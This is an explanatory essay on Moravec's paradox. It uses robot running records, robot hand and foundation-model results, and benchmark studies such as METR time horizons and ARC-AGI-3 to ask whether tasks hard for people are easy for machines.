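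The kind of neural network behind chatbots can play chess well when trained on it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama model on chess and estimated its strength at 2,630 Elo, higher than about 90% of grandmasters. General chatbots are weak at chess because they are trained to predict all kinds of text, and chess is a tiny part of it. Skill at one game also may not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess in *Game Arena* but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 was the clear winner.

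Machines could talk fluently while playing chess badly, which is consistent with Erdil's ranking. The ranking compares how hard it is to build a machine for each task, and a machine built for one task may be useless at another. It doesn't imply that a system that manages a harder task can also manage the easier ones. People can also be good at language and bad at chess. Nearly everyone can hold a conversation, but most of them would lose to a cheap chess computer.

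Building a good chess player takes much less computation and data than building a good talker, which is consistent with the ranking. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has an Elo rating of 2,697 because it contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Without that network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The chess network alone rates 2,987, so Queen would be expected to score only about 16% of the points against it.

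## How machines learned to run before they could use their hands

A chess position stays the same while a computer calculates, and a chatbot can take ten seconds to reply without harm. A robot that has begun to topple has well under a second to put a foot in the right place. It also has to work out where everything is from its own sensors, whereas a chess program receives the exact position. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) add that mistakes have physical consequences and that a robot can't reset the world and try again.

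### Sensing, estimating, acting and correcting

A robot controls its movements by repeating a loop. It reads its sensors, estimates where its body and the objects around it are, sends commands to its motors, and then reads the sensors again to correct any errors. No single movement has to be exact, as long as the errors stay small until the next round can fix them.

A robot's corrections may come too late if its control loop is slow. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a humanoid robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, reached 14.5 metres per second in a practice sprint. At that speed, a program using measurements a twentieth of a second old would place the robot more than 70 centimetres behind its actual position.

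Contact causes trouble even in a fast loop, because forces change so abruptly. While a foot is in the air, a small error in its estimated height hardly matters. Once it lands, the ground pushes back, and a program that notices a few milliseconds late will keep driving the leg downwards. Hands have the same problem. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard and its program places the board 5 millimetres further away than it is. The arm will try to reach a point behind the surface, and will press on it with

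force = stiffness × position error

If a robot arm writing on a board aims its pen 5 millimetres behind the surface, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre would press with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram sack, and would probably ruin the pen. At 200 newtons per metre, the force would be 1 newton. Engineers have known for over 40 years how to make an arm behave like a soft spring when it pushes into the board and a stiff one when it moves along it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). But they must know a lot about the robot, the surroundings and the task beforehand, so the method suits factories better than kitchens.

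Friction is something a robot often can't know beforehand. To lift a glass between two fingers, a hand needs

2 × friction coefficient × grip force ≥ weight of the glass

To hold a glass weighing 3 newtons with a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers must each press with 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.1, each must press with 15. A camera may not reveal the difference. A person feels the glass begin to slip and tightens their grip, but a robot without a sense of touch detects the slip only when the glass is already falling.

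Soft objects make the estimating step much harder. A wooden block on a table rests on one of its six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) gives the example of a T-shirt. When a robot picks up one corner, the rest of the shirt moves, so the robot has to look again before it can plan the next step.

The human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). If each degree of freedom allowed only ten positions, the hand could form about 10^24 shapes. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, but Newman writes that none of these tiny sensors can withstand heavy use. He thinks no robot hand comes close to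 the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

Most robots don't have fingers like ours. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks notes that the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Its only degree of freedom is opening and closing.

### Practising in simulation

In 2015 humanoid robots often fell over. Engineers wrote a separate program for each kind of movement, based on simplified physics. For instance, they might treat a leg as an upside-down pendulum and calculate where to put the foot so that the body wouldn't tip too far. These equations left out much of what happens when a heavy machine steps on uneven ground.

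Since then, engineers have mostly switched to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and receives a score. They run many copies of a simulated robot. The network reads each copy's joint angles and tilt and sends commands to its motors. It scores points for moving at the right speed and loses them for falling over. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely, and the cycle repeats. Engineers usually vary the simulated friction, weights and shoves so that the network doesn't depend on one set of conditions. When the network performs well enough, they copy it onto a real robot.

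Learning to run in a simulator resembles the way AlphaZero learned chess. The laws of motion are the rules, the simulator supplies as much practice as anyone wants to pay for, and a fall is as easy to detect as checkmate. Simulated falls also do no harm, whereas an infant learning to walk can get hurt.

Reinforcement learning was an old idea, but it needed better motors before it could work outside the simulator. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors "just breaks" when the network makes a mistake. In his view, reinforcement learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, but "the hardware was the enabler". Kim's group developed electric motors that give way a little under a sudden impact. The current through the motors is also closely proportional to the force they produce, so each motor doubles as a force sensor. From about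 2016, these motors began to replace heavy hydraulic machinery in legged robots.

### Faster than the human records

On 19 April 2026, robots ran a half marathon in Beijing on a track separated from the human runners by barriers. Jones (2026) reports in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* that the winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. The best robot a year earlier had taken more than two hours and 40 minutes. The course had slopes, bends and narrow sections. One robot fell at the starting line and another hit a barrier.

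About 40% of the robots navigated by themselves, and people steered the rest by remote control. A remote-controlled robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But according to CGTN (2026), the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so its official time was about 58 minutes. The title went to the fastest robot that had navigated by itself. Honor made both robots.

In August, at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra from a Beijing research centre ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The 2025 winner took more than 20 seconds. The same model also beat the human records over 400 and 1,500 metres, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

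| Race | Robot's time | Men's record | Robot's average speed (m/s) | Man's average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Half marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 7.0 | 6.1 |

The Beijing government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous, so nobody should have been steering the sprinters. But the robots could not stop, and several, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish. Staff sprayed sparking machines with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of the runners away on stretchers, according to the Associated Press article *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026).

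The record-breaking robots were also barely humanoid. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst, told Live Science that the designers had removed the hands, wrists and several other joints, which made the robots lighter and easier to coordinate. Majumdar (2026) reports in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* that Honor made its robot's legs 10 centimetres longer for the games. Walter considers locomotion "mostly solved" and calls handling objects the biggest remaining challenge.

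### Models that control robot arms

Simulation has helped less with hands, because a greasy pan or a shirt is harder to simulate than a running track. Researchers have relied more on examples of people doing the work. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from many tasks, and often from many robots, before engineers adapt it to a new job.

Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, set the pattern. Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google started with a language model that could also interpret pictures. Over 17 months, workers used remote control to guide 13 robots through more than 130,000 small tasks, such as picking things up and putting them in drawers. Google then trained the model on recordings of these tasks to write robot commands the same way it wrote words.

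RT-2 took an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera as input, and produced a row of numbers specifying the gripper's target position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model produced another row. A simple task could take dozens of rounds. In one test, the researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph was on the counter. It did, although she had never appeared in its robot data, because the model had learned who she was from the internet and had learned how to move a can from the robot data.

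The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of 15 everyday tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as using a key or washing a greasy pan. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted many of them after adapting its latest model to each, mostly with less than nine hours of new data per task. On average, the robots completed the tasks 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through them. They managed the hardest task in three of Holson's five categories, including going through a self-closing door.

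The difference between 52% and 72% is what we'd expect from tasks with several steps. A robot that gets each step right 88% of the time will complete a five-step task only about 53% of the time (0.88^5). Physical Intelligence also adapted a model that had learned from pictures and text but hadn't trained on other robot tasks. That model completed none of the chores and got only 9% of the way on average, so what it had learned from pictures and text evidently didn't help much.

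Success rates rose quickly on simpler work. In April 2026 Generalist, another company that builds robot foundation models, announced GEN-1. The model first learned from wearable-device recordings of people working with their hands. These recordings total half a million hours, about as long as a person is awake in 86 years. With about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 then succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model managed 64%, and a version without the earlier training managed 19%. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems.

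GEN-1 also folded 200 boxes and packed 1,800 blocks in a row without anyone stepping in. With a 99% success rate, it would get through 200 boxes without a failure about 13% of the time, and 1,800 blocks about once in 70 million attempts. So the robot must have been much more reliable than 99% with the blocks, or it recovered from its mistakes. Generalist reports that it does recover. When a washer slipped in the gripper, for example, the robot might put it down and pick it up again, or use the other hand.

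Generalist chose these tasks itself and says that others it tried didn't reach 99%. Holson, an outsider, was looking for chores that robots couldn't do. The jump from 52% to 99% therefore reflects easier tasks as well as a better model.

Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tested whether a robot could learn from a single demonstration. A person performs a task for 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the robot then attempts it without further training. GEN-1.5 keeps the last 30 seconds of video in memory, including the demonstration, and plans its movements in steps of a hundredth of a second. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening zips and taking money out of a wallet. After a little training on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

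Some of its solutions were new. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot did the same with a banana. When it had a dustpan instead, it lifted the block on the pan and tipped it into the bowl. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at the chip company Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic. Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that he warned that learning from one demonstration depends on how close the new task is to what the model has already seen. A zip like thousands it has already seen is a much easier test than an unfamiliar job.

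### Hotels, restaurants and homes

The Beijing games also included 21 practical contests. Daily News' *China Focus Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes a mock hotel where each team had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock a room and make beds. In a mock restaurant, robots had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were off by more than a minute. A separate contest tested hand skills, including picking up beans with tweezers and connecting flexible cables. CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) explains that connecting a cable tests vision, alignment and force at once. Newman, who watched a handful of videos from the games, saw some impressive feats and "a lot of spectacular failures".

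A public contest is still better evidence than a company's video, which might show the one success in a hundred attempts. Most robots do best in familiar places. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that with enough data a model can succeed almost every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

By October 2026, companies were using these models for paid work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody inside the loader, and a robot that smooths the edges of parts used to build robots of the same type. The announcement gives no success rates. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, published the same month, describes a San Francisco company betting on humanoids to clean homes, where earlier automation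 had struggled with clutter. An imperfect robot could still provide a useful cleaning service if someone is ready to help it, so the existence of the service doesn't tell us how much the robot does alone.

Robots can fold T-shirts, and GEN-1 folded 86 in a row. But The Conversation's article, also from October, concluded that no robot could reliably do all the laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Zador and colleagues write that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

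### Robots driven by people

When a robot fails to plug in a cable, its hand may be too clumsy or its program may be giving the wrong commands. If a person can plug in the cable by operating the same robot remotely, the body is good enough, and the fault must be in the program or the sensing it relies on.

By this test, the program is often to blame. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses. But some tasks are beyond a particular body. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside. Its program was good enough to peel an orange, but the robot needed a metal tool because its gripper couldn't do the job.

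When a person operates a robot, their failure at a task is harder to interpret than their success. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, points out that the operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, and can't do much with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. He guesses that this limits precision to about 1 to 3 centimetres. An operator who fumbles with a key may be failing because of the control link, and might do much better with the same robot hand if they could feel through it.

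Video and recordings of remotely operated robots contain few of the signals needed for force control, according to Scott Kuindersma, who worked for many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A model trained on this data learns which positions to move through, but not how hard to push. One remedy is for the robot to move slowly, so that small errors don't produce large forces. Using the same motors, Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

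"Remote-controlled" also means different things for legs and for hands. In the half marathon, the operator presumably chose only the direction and pace, because nobody could place each foot of a robot running at seven metres per second. The robot kept its own balance, so a remote-controlled run is good evidence of what machines can do. The autonomous winner took only 4% longer than the remote-controlled robot. An operator who makes a robot fold a shirt supplies nearly all of the skill, so a remote-controlled chore mostly shows what the person can do. In the practical contests at the Beijing games, the organisers gave remote-controlled robots half the points of autonomous ones.

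### Legs before hands

Robots can now outrun every human but still can't do laundry reliably. If skills were harder for machines the longer natural selection had worked on them, robots should have mastered using hands before running, because walking on four legs is roughly 200 times as old as an efficient grip between thumb and fingers.

The order in which robots learned to walk doesn't fit Erdil's account either. In 2015, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot was already trotting up stairs and recovering from kicks, while two-legged robots kept falling over. Robots learned to walk on four legs, then on two, and are now learning to use their hands. These skills evolved in the same order, which is closer to Moravec's expectation that robots would retrace evolution.

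A defender of Erdil could reply that running on a track is a very small part of what legs evolved to do. Animals run over rocks, through mud and after prey that changes direction, while a track has predictable ground and a fixed finish line. When Quanta Magazine asked in 2026 whether two of the best humanoids could handle any stairs or doorway, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved either. Robots' legs would have a smaller lead over their hands if we compared unfamiliar terrain with unfamiliar kitchens, instead of a track with a kitchen. But they would probably still lead, since the half-marathon course included more than ten types of terrain and robots completed it at record speed.

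Motors may explain much of the speed. In the table, the human runners slow down sharply as the races get longer, while Tiangong Ultra was slightly faster over 1,500 metres than over 400. People tire and the robot's motors didn't, which has little to do with skill. A motorcycle can also beat Bolt, but it doesn't have to stay upright on two legs. More power wouldn't have stopped the robots of 2015 from falling over, because they needed better control.

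Power hasn't been enough to match faster animals, either. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) notes that robot motors already exceed muscle in peak torque and in power for their weight, but that four-legged robots remain much slower than mammals. Small errors in estimating the robot's state and the timing of each footfall add up until it becomes unstable or wastes energy. The paper gives a general rule for how an animal's top speed depends on its mass:

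top speed = 25.5 × m^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × m^(−0.6)))

Based on its mass, a 70-kilogram animal should reach a top speed of about 63 kilometres per hour. Honor's robot peaked at 52 in its practice sprint, and Usain Bolt at about 44. People are slow for their size, so outrunning them is a low standard for a robot.

This supports Erdil's view better than the flat track does. Running on two legs is only a few times older than the human grip, so races between robots and people are a weak test of whether a skill's age matters. Four-legged running is far older, and animals are still better at it than robots. But the human grip is newer than four-legged running and has been harder to copy, which counts against his view. A four-legged robot that is slower than a dog can still trot, climb stairs and recover from a kick, while a robot hand can't yet do most of what a child's hand does.

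Using a hand draws on much older abilities, such as seeing an object and reaching for it, but running draws on old abilities too, so Erdil could not easily use this to explain why machines ran first. The features of the control problem explain the order more simply. A runner mostly touches the ground, which is firm and much the same from one step to the next. A hand touches thousands of different things, many of them soft, slippery or easily broken, and has to apply a different force to each.

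## Whether the reversal is real and whether evolution explains it

Machines played championship chess before they could hold a conversation, and they still can't use their hands as well as a child. This reverses the order of difficulty for people. But three tasks can be ordered in only six ways, so an exact reversal would occur by chance one time in six even if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were unrelated. Three tasks are therefore too few to show that what is hard for people is generally easy for machines, which is the version of Moravec's paradox that many people now repeat.

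Narayanan argues that this general version is a selection effect, a pattern produced by which tasks people looked at.

### The tasks nobody talks about

To test the paradox, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests, we would take a sample of tasks, find out how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Nobody has done this. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. Narayanan's examples fall into four groups:

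| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Telling how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

If we forget the tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, the remaining ones will seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Programmers solve thousands of easy tasks like tic-tac-toe every day, and these get no attention. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, like picking hit songs, because hardly anyone makes progress on them. They work on football, which is hard for machines, because people prove that it can be done, and on web search, which is hard for people, because it is so useful.

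We can work out how strong this illusion would be. Suppose we score each task's difficulty for people (x) and for machines (y) from −1 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Assume that all scores are equally common and that x tells us nothing about y, so that the correlation across all tasks is zero. Now keep only the tasks where one score is positive and the other is negative. Both scores still average zero. Ignoring the minus signs, each score is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average size is 1/2 and its average square is 1/3. The product xy is always negative, and its average is −1/2 × 1/2 = −1/4. This gives

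correlation = average of xy / √(average of x² × average of y²) = (−1/4) / (1/3) = −0.75

Someone who looked only at the interesting tasks would thus find a strong negative correlation even when there is none across all tasks. They could find one even if tasks that are hard for people tended to be hard for machines too. If both scores still average zero among the tasks they keep, the correlation must be negative, because xy is negative for every one of those tasks.

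If the reversal were an illusion of this kind, the tasks would form two clumps, and human and machine difficulty would still be uncorrelated within each. Among tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, for example, the hardest for people would be no easier for machines than the rest. We would expect the trend to continue within the clumps if the reversal were real, but nobody has the data to check.

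Narayanan has no such data either. His examples show that all four groups exist, but not how many tasks each contains. It isn't clear how to count them. Adding two numbers could be one task or, if every sum counts separately, billions of tasks that are easy for machines. The overall correlation could take almost any value, depending on which tasks are listed. A fixed list, such as everything that people do for pay, would at least make the question answerable.

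### How people came to choose chess, language and movement

Chess became a test for computers in the 1950s, before anyone knew how hard it would be for them. Researchers chose it partly for its tidy rules, so they did lean towards tasks that might be easy for machines. Movement became the standard example of a task that is hard for machines because roboticists such as Moravec had struggled with it. Erdil already knew how far machines had got with each of the three tasks when he ranked them in December 2024.

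The tasks are therefore a poor sample, and we can infer almost nothing from them about whether machines will be good at, say, predicting share prices. But this selection effect doesn't change the fact that a good chess program took far less computation and data to build than a program that converses well.

Moravec's early writing also provides a partial test that doesn't depend on hindsight. In 1976 he named seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning as the hardest things to automate. Computers were then bad at all three, and they couldn't beat a chess master either. They mastered chess first, as he would have expected.

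### Measured difficulty for people and for AI

Several recent studies have compared difficulty for people and for AI across a set of tasks. The tasks involve text and computer work, but not robots. Most of the studies measure difficulty for people by how well they did or how long they took, and none measures how hard the tasks seemed to them.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested people and nine language models on the same exercises, such as judging the mood of a text, ranking documents by relevance and rating how similar two sentences are. It ranked 19 combinations of exercise and language by how well people did, and again by how well the models did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. For individual models, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. The models thus tended to do badly on the same exercises as people,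 which is the opposite of Moravec's paradox. But with only 19 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Bad questions may account for part of the correlation. One exercise asked which emotion a short text expressed. People got 45.8% right and GPT-5 got 37.5%, but the two people who did the exercise agreed on only about half of the texts. If a complaint about customers' dull jokes could be sad or angry, an answer key that accepts only one will arbitrarily mark some people and models wrong. The study also used only three human annotators, all co-authors, and tested people on just 20 to 50 items per exercise.

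XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. A job counted as easy for people if a skilled user needed less than half an hour, and hard if it took more than two hours. It counted as easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70% of the marks, and hard if they averaged less than 30%. Of the jobs that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the agents. Of the jobs that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, while 44.4% were hard.

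The 11.1% is weaker evidence for Moravec's paradox than it looks. If the percentages cover all 108 jobs, the only division that fits is 9 jobs that were easy for people, 61 in between and 38 that were hard, so the 11.1% is one job out of nine. Agents also found 63% of all the jobs hard, so we would expect few easy ones in any group. The time people needed did help predict the agents' results, since the share of jobs agents found hard rose with it, from 44% to 57% to 76%.

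The agents often struggled with short jobs because of problems with seeing and timing. In one job, an advertisement moves around the screen while the user tries to book a trip. A person follows it and clicks the close button, but an agent takes a screenshot, thinks, and then clicks where the button used to be, much as a robot with a slow control loop reacts to where its foot was.

The closest relation comes from software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, from one-second questions to projects that take many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and had AI models attempt them all. The logarithm of the human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. They work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which describes each model by its time horizon, the length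 of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h/t)))

The slope β is about 0.6 on these tasks, so each doubling of the time a task takes a human multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

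The fit is looser for individual tasks, since a model can reliably complete one task and reliably fail another that takes people a similar time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

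Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose as that time went from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

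Other measures of human difficulty have done worse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took six sets of questions and estimated how hard each question was from the answers of thousands of language models. Their method assumes that

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model's ability − question's difficulty)))

and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. A question that only the ablest models answer correctly gets a high difficulty. Kordi and colleagues then compared these estimates with common signs of human difficulty, such as school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, but in a broad exam the correlation with answer length was −0.28.

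Kordi and colleagues concluded that different things are hard for models and for people. Their evidence is weak because they inferred what is hard for people from indirect signs instead of measuring how well people did. A question with a long answer may be easy, and a fact that schools teach to 16-year-olds may be no harder to remember than one they teach to 12-year-olds.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers, and used how well human markers agreed to measure how hard each question was for people to mark. This difficulty had no observed effect on how well the models did, and some of the easiest questions for people to mark were the hardest for the models. However, all the results came from the same ten questions, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relation.

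*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) came closest to finding a reversal. Belotti and colleagues gave 23 language models eight of the dull tasks that economists use to measure how hard people will work for money. The models added three numbers correctly every time, but they counted the zeros in a table of 150 digits correctly only 27.2% of the time. According to the paper, economists have traditionally considered addition the more demanding task.

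But the lowest score was 25.0%, on small sudoku puzzles, which most people would call harder than either. No people took the tests for comparison, and the models had a strict limit on how much they could write, which may have lowered their sudoku scores the most. Counting zeros is also hard only for some kinds of machine. A spreadsheet can do it instantly when the table is text, but these models received a picture.

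None of these studies found anything like the strong negative relation between human difficulty and AI difficulty that the popular version of the paradox implies. In text and software, tasks that are harder for people are usually either harder for AI too or about as hard for it as other tasks.

### Agreement within a domain and reversal between domains

Erdil's ranking could still be right, because it compares whole domains and most of these studies compare tasks within one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows how far apart domains can be. In March 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes for software and reasoning. For operating a computer through its screen or web pages, their horizons were about 50 times shorter, or around two minutes. METR had to assume that the slope was 0.6 there too. With these figures, the formula above gives:

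| Task | Time a person needs | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 25 minutes | 77% |
| Software | 50 minutes | 65% |
| Software | 100 minutes | 50% |
| Operating a computer | 1 minute | 65% |
| Operating a computer | 2 minutes | 50% |
| Operating a computer | 4 minutes | 35% |

Within each domain, the AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, but the domain matters more than the length of the task. The AI is more likely to finish an hour and a half of programming than four minutes of clicking. Pooling the six tasks gives a correlation of about +0.2 between the logarithm of human time and the AI's success, so longer tasks look slightly easier.

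The same pattern could hold for chess, language and movement. A chess puzzle that needs a deeper search is harder for both people and programs, and icy ground is harder to walk on than dry pavement for both a person and a robot. But the hardest chess puzzle may still be easier for a machine than loading a dishwasher. This would also fit Erdil's belief that brains and neural networks are fundamentally alike, if evolution has prepared us for some domains much better than others.

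A proper test of the ranking would measure many domains and compare them. The nearest thing is a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found, according to Nguyen and Fithian, that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. We would expect this if the tasks came from domains as far apart as those in the table, but human time can also be a poor guide within a single domain. METR notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of half an hour to an hour. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow much with the length of the video.

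### ARC-AGI-3 and tests chosen to be hard for machines

Some test makers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the aim of every version of ARC, a series of puzzle tests for AI. Kwa and colleagues say that AI tests commonly favour tasks that current models struggle with compared with people. Poor scores on such a test don't show how common these tasks are.

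The latest version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that some people solved each one. Many games had six or more solvers, but an average person would probably fail at some.

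The test also rewards efficiency. The score for each level is

score = (human number of actions / AI's number of actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions a better-than-average solver took. An AI that needs 20 actions where that person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops an AI that takes more than about five times as many actions as people do. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%, so they must have finished very few levels.

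Eight months later, the best models scored far higher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), he quotes ARC Prize's results, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra also scored 95.8% on the previous version of the test, where the best score in May 2025 was 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

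This history doesn't fit well with an evolutionary explanation. The foundation built the games around abilities that it regards as innate, such as recognising that objects persist and collide, or that some things act with a purpose. If machines struggle with whatever people evolved long ago to do, they should have taken longer to do well at these games. Erdil could reply that the games wait for each move and involve almost no seeing or moving, so they mainly test reasoning, which is new in evolutionary terms. But then evolution doesn't explain why people were so far ahead of the machines in March.

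The games do help machines to learn in one way, because a computer can check whether a player has finished a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could use such checks with the earlier puzzles, by having a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation suspects that this had happened, deliberately or not. When Google's Gemini 3 attempted a puzzle, its reasoning used ARC's code for green, colour 3, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. That evidence concerns only the earlier puzzles, and the November scores don't show whether models improved at the new games through similar practice or through better reasoning in general.

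### Data and feedback as a rival explanation

Perhaps machines first master the tasks that offer plenty of examples and quick, reliable feedback. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate any domain if the underlying model has learned enough about it and a computer can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Narayanan makes a similar suggestion about law. An AI can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good, the way it can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won each. On this view, the order in which machines master skills needn't have anything to do with biology.

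Physical Intelligence applies the idea to robots and attributes Moravec's paradox to scarce data. If a skill can't be learned from what is on the web, engineers have to program it by hand, and the result is poor. No amount of text can make up for the missing data, just as nobody could learn to see without pictures.

Language models are trained on far more data than robots are. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 95,000 years to read the 12 trillion words that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, wrote in *Science Robotics* in 2025 of a "100,000-year data gap" between language models and robots. Companies have since collected much more data for training robots. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings for GEN-1 would take 57 years to play without a break, but reading Llama's training text would take about 1,700 times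 as long. The comparison is rough, because an hour of video and hand movements contains much more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of it may be useless to a robot.

Feedback is also slow for robots. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, and a simulator detects a fall as soon as it happens. A robot takes minutes to scrub a real pan, and then somebody has to judge whether the pan is clean and grease it again for the next attempt.

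The best evidence that data matters comes from experiments that change the data but keep the task the same. GEN-1's success rate fell from 99% to 19% without its recordings. Natural selection can't explain the difference, because the evolution of human hands was the same in both cases. This result also fits Erdil's view, which treats data as a second cause alongside evolution, so we need cases where the two explanations make different predictions.

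### Image recognition

Seeing is far older than language, and an animal that can't tell food from a predator soon dies. By Erdil's two conditions, great age and great value, object recognition should therefore have been harder for machines than language, but machines managed it about a decade earlier.

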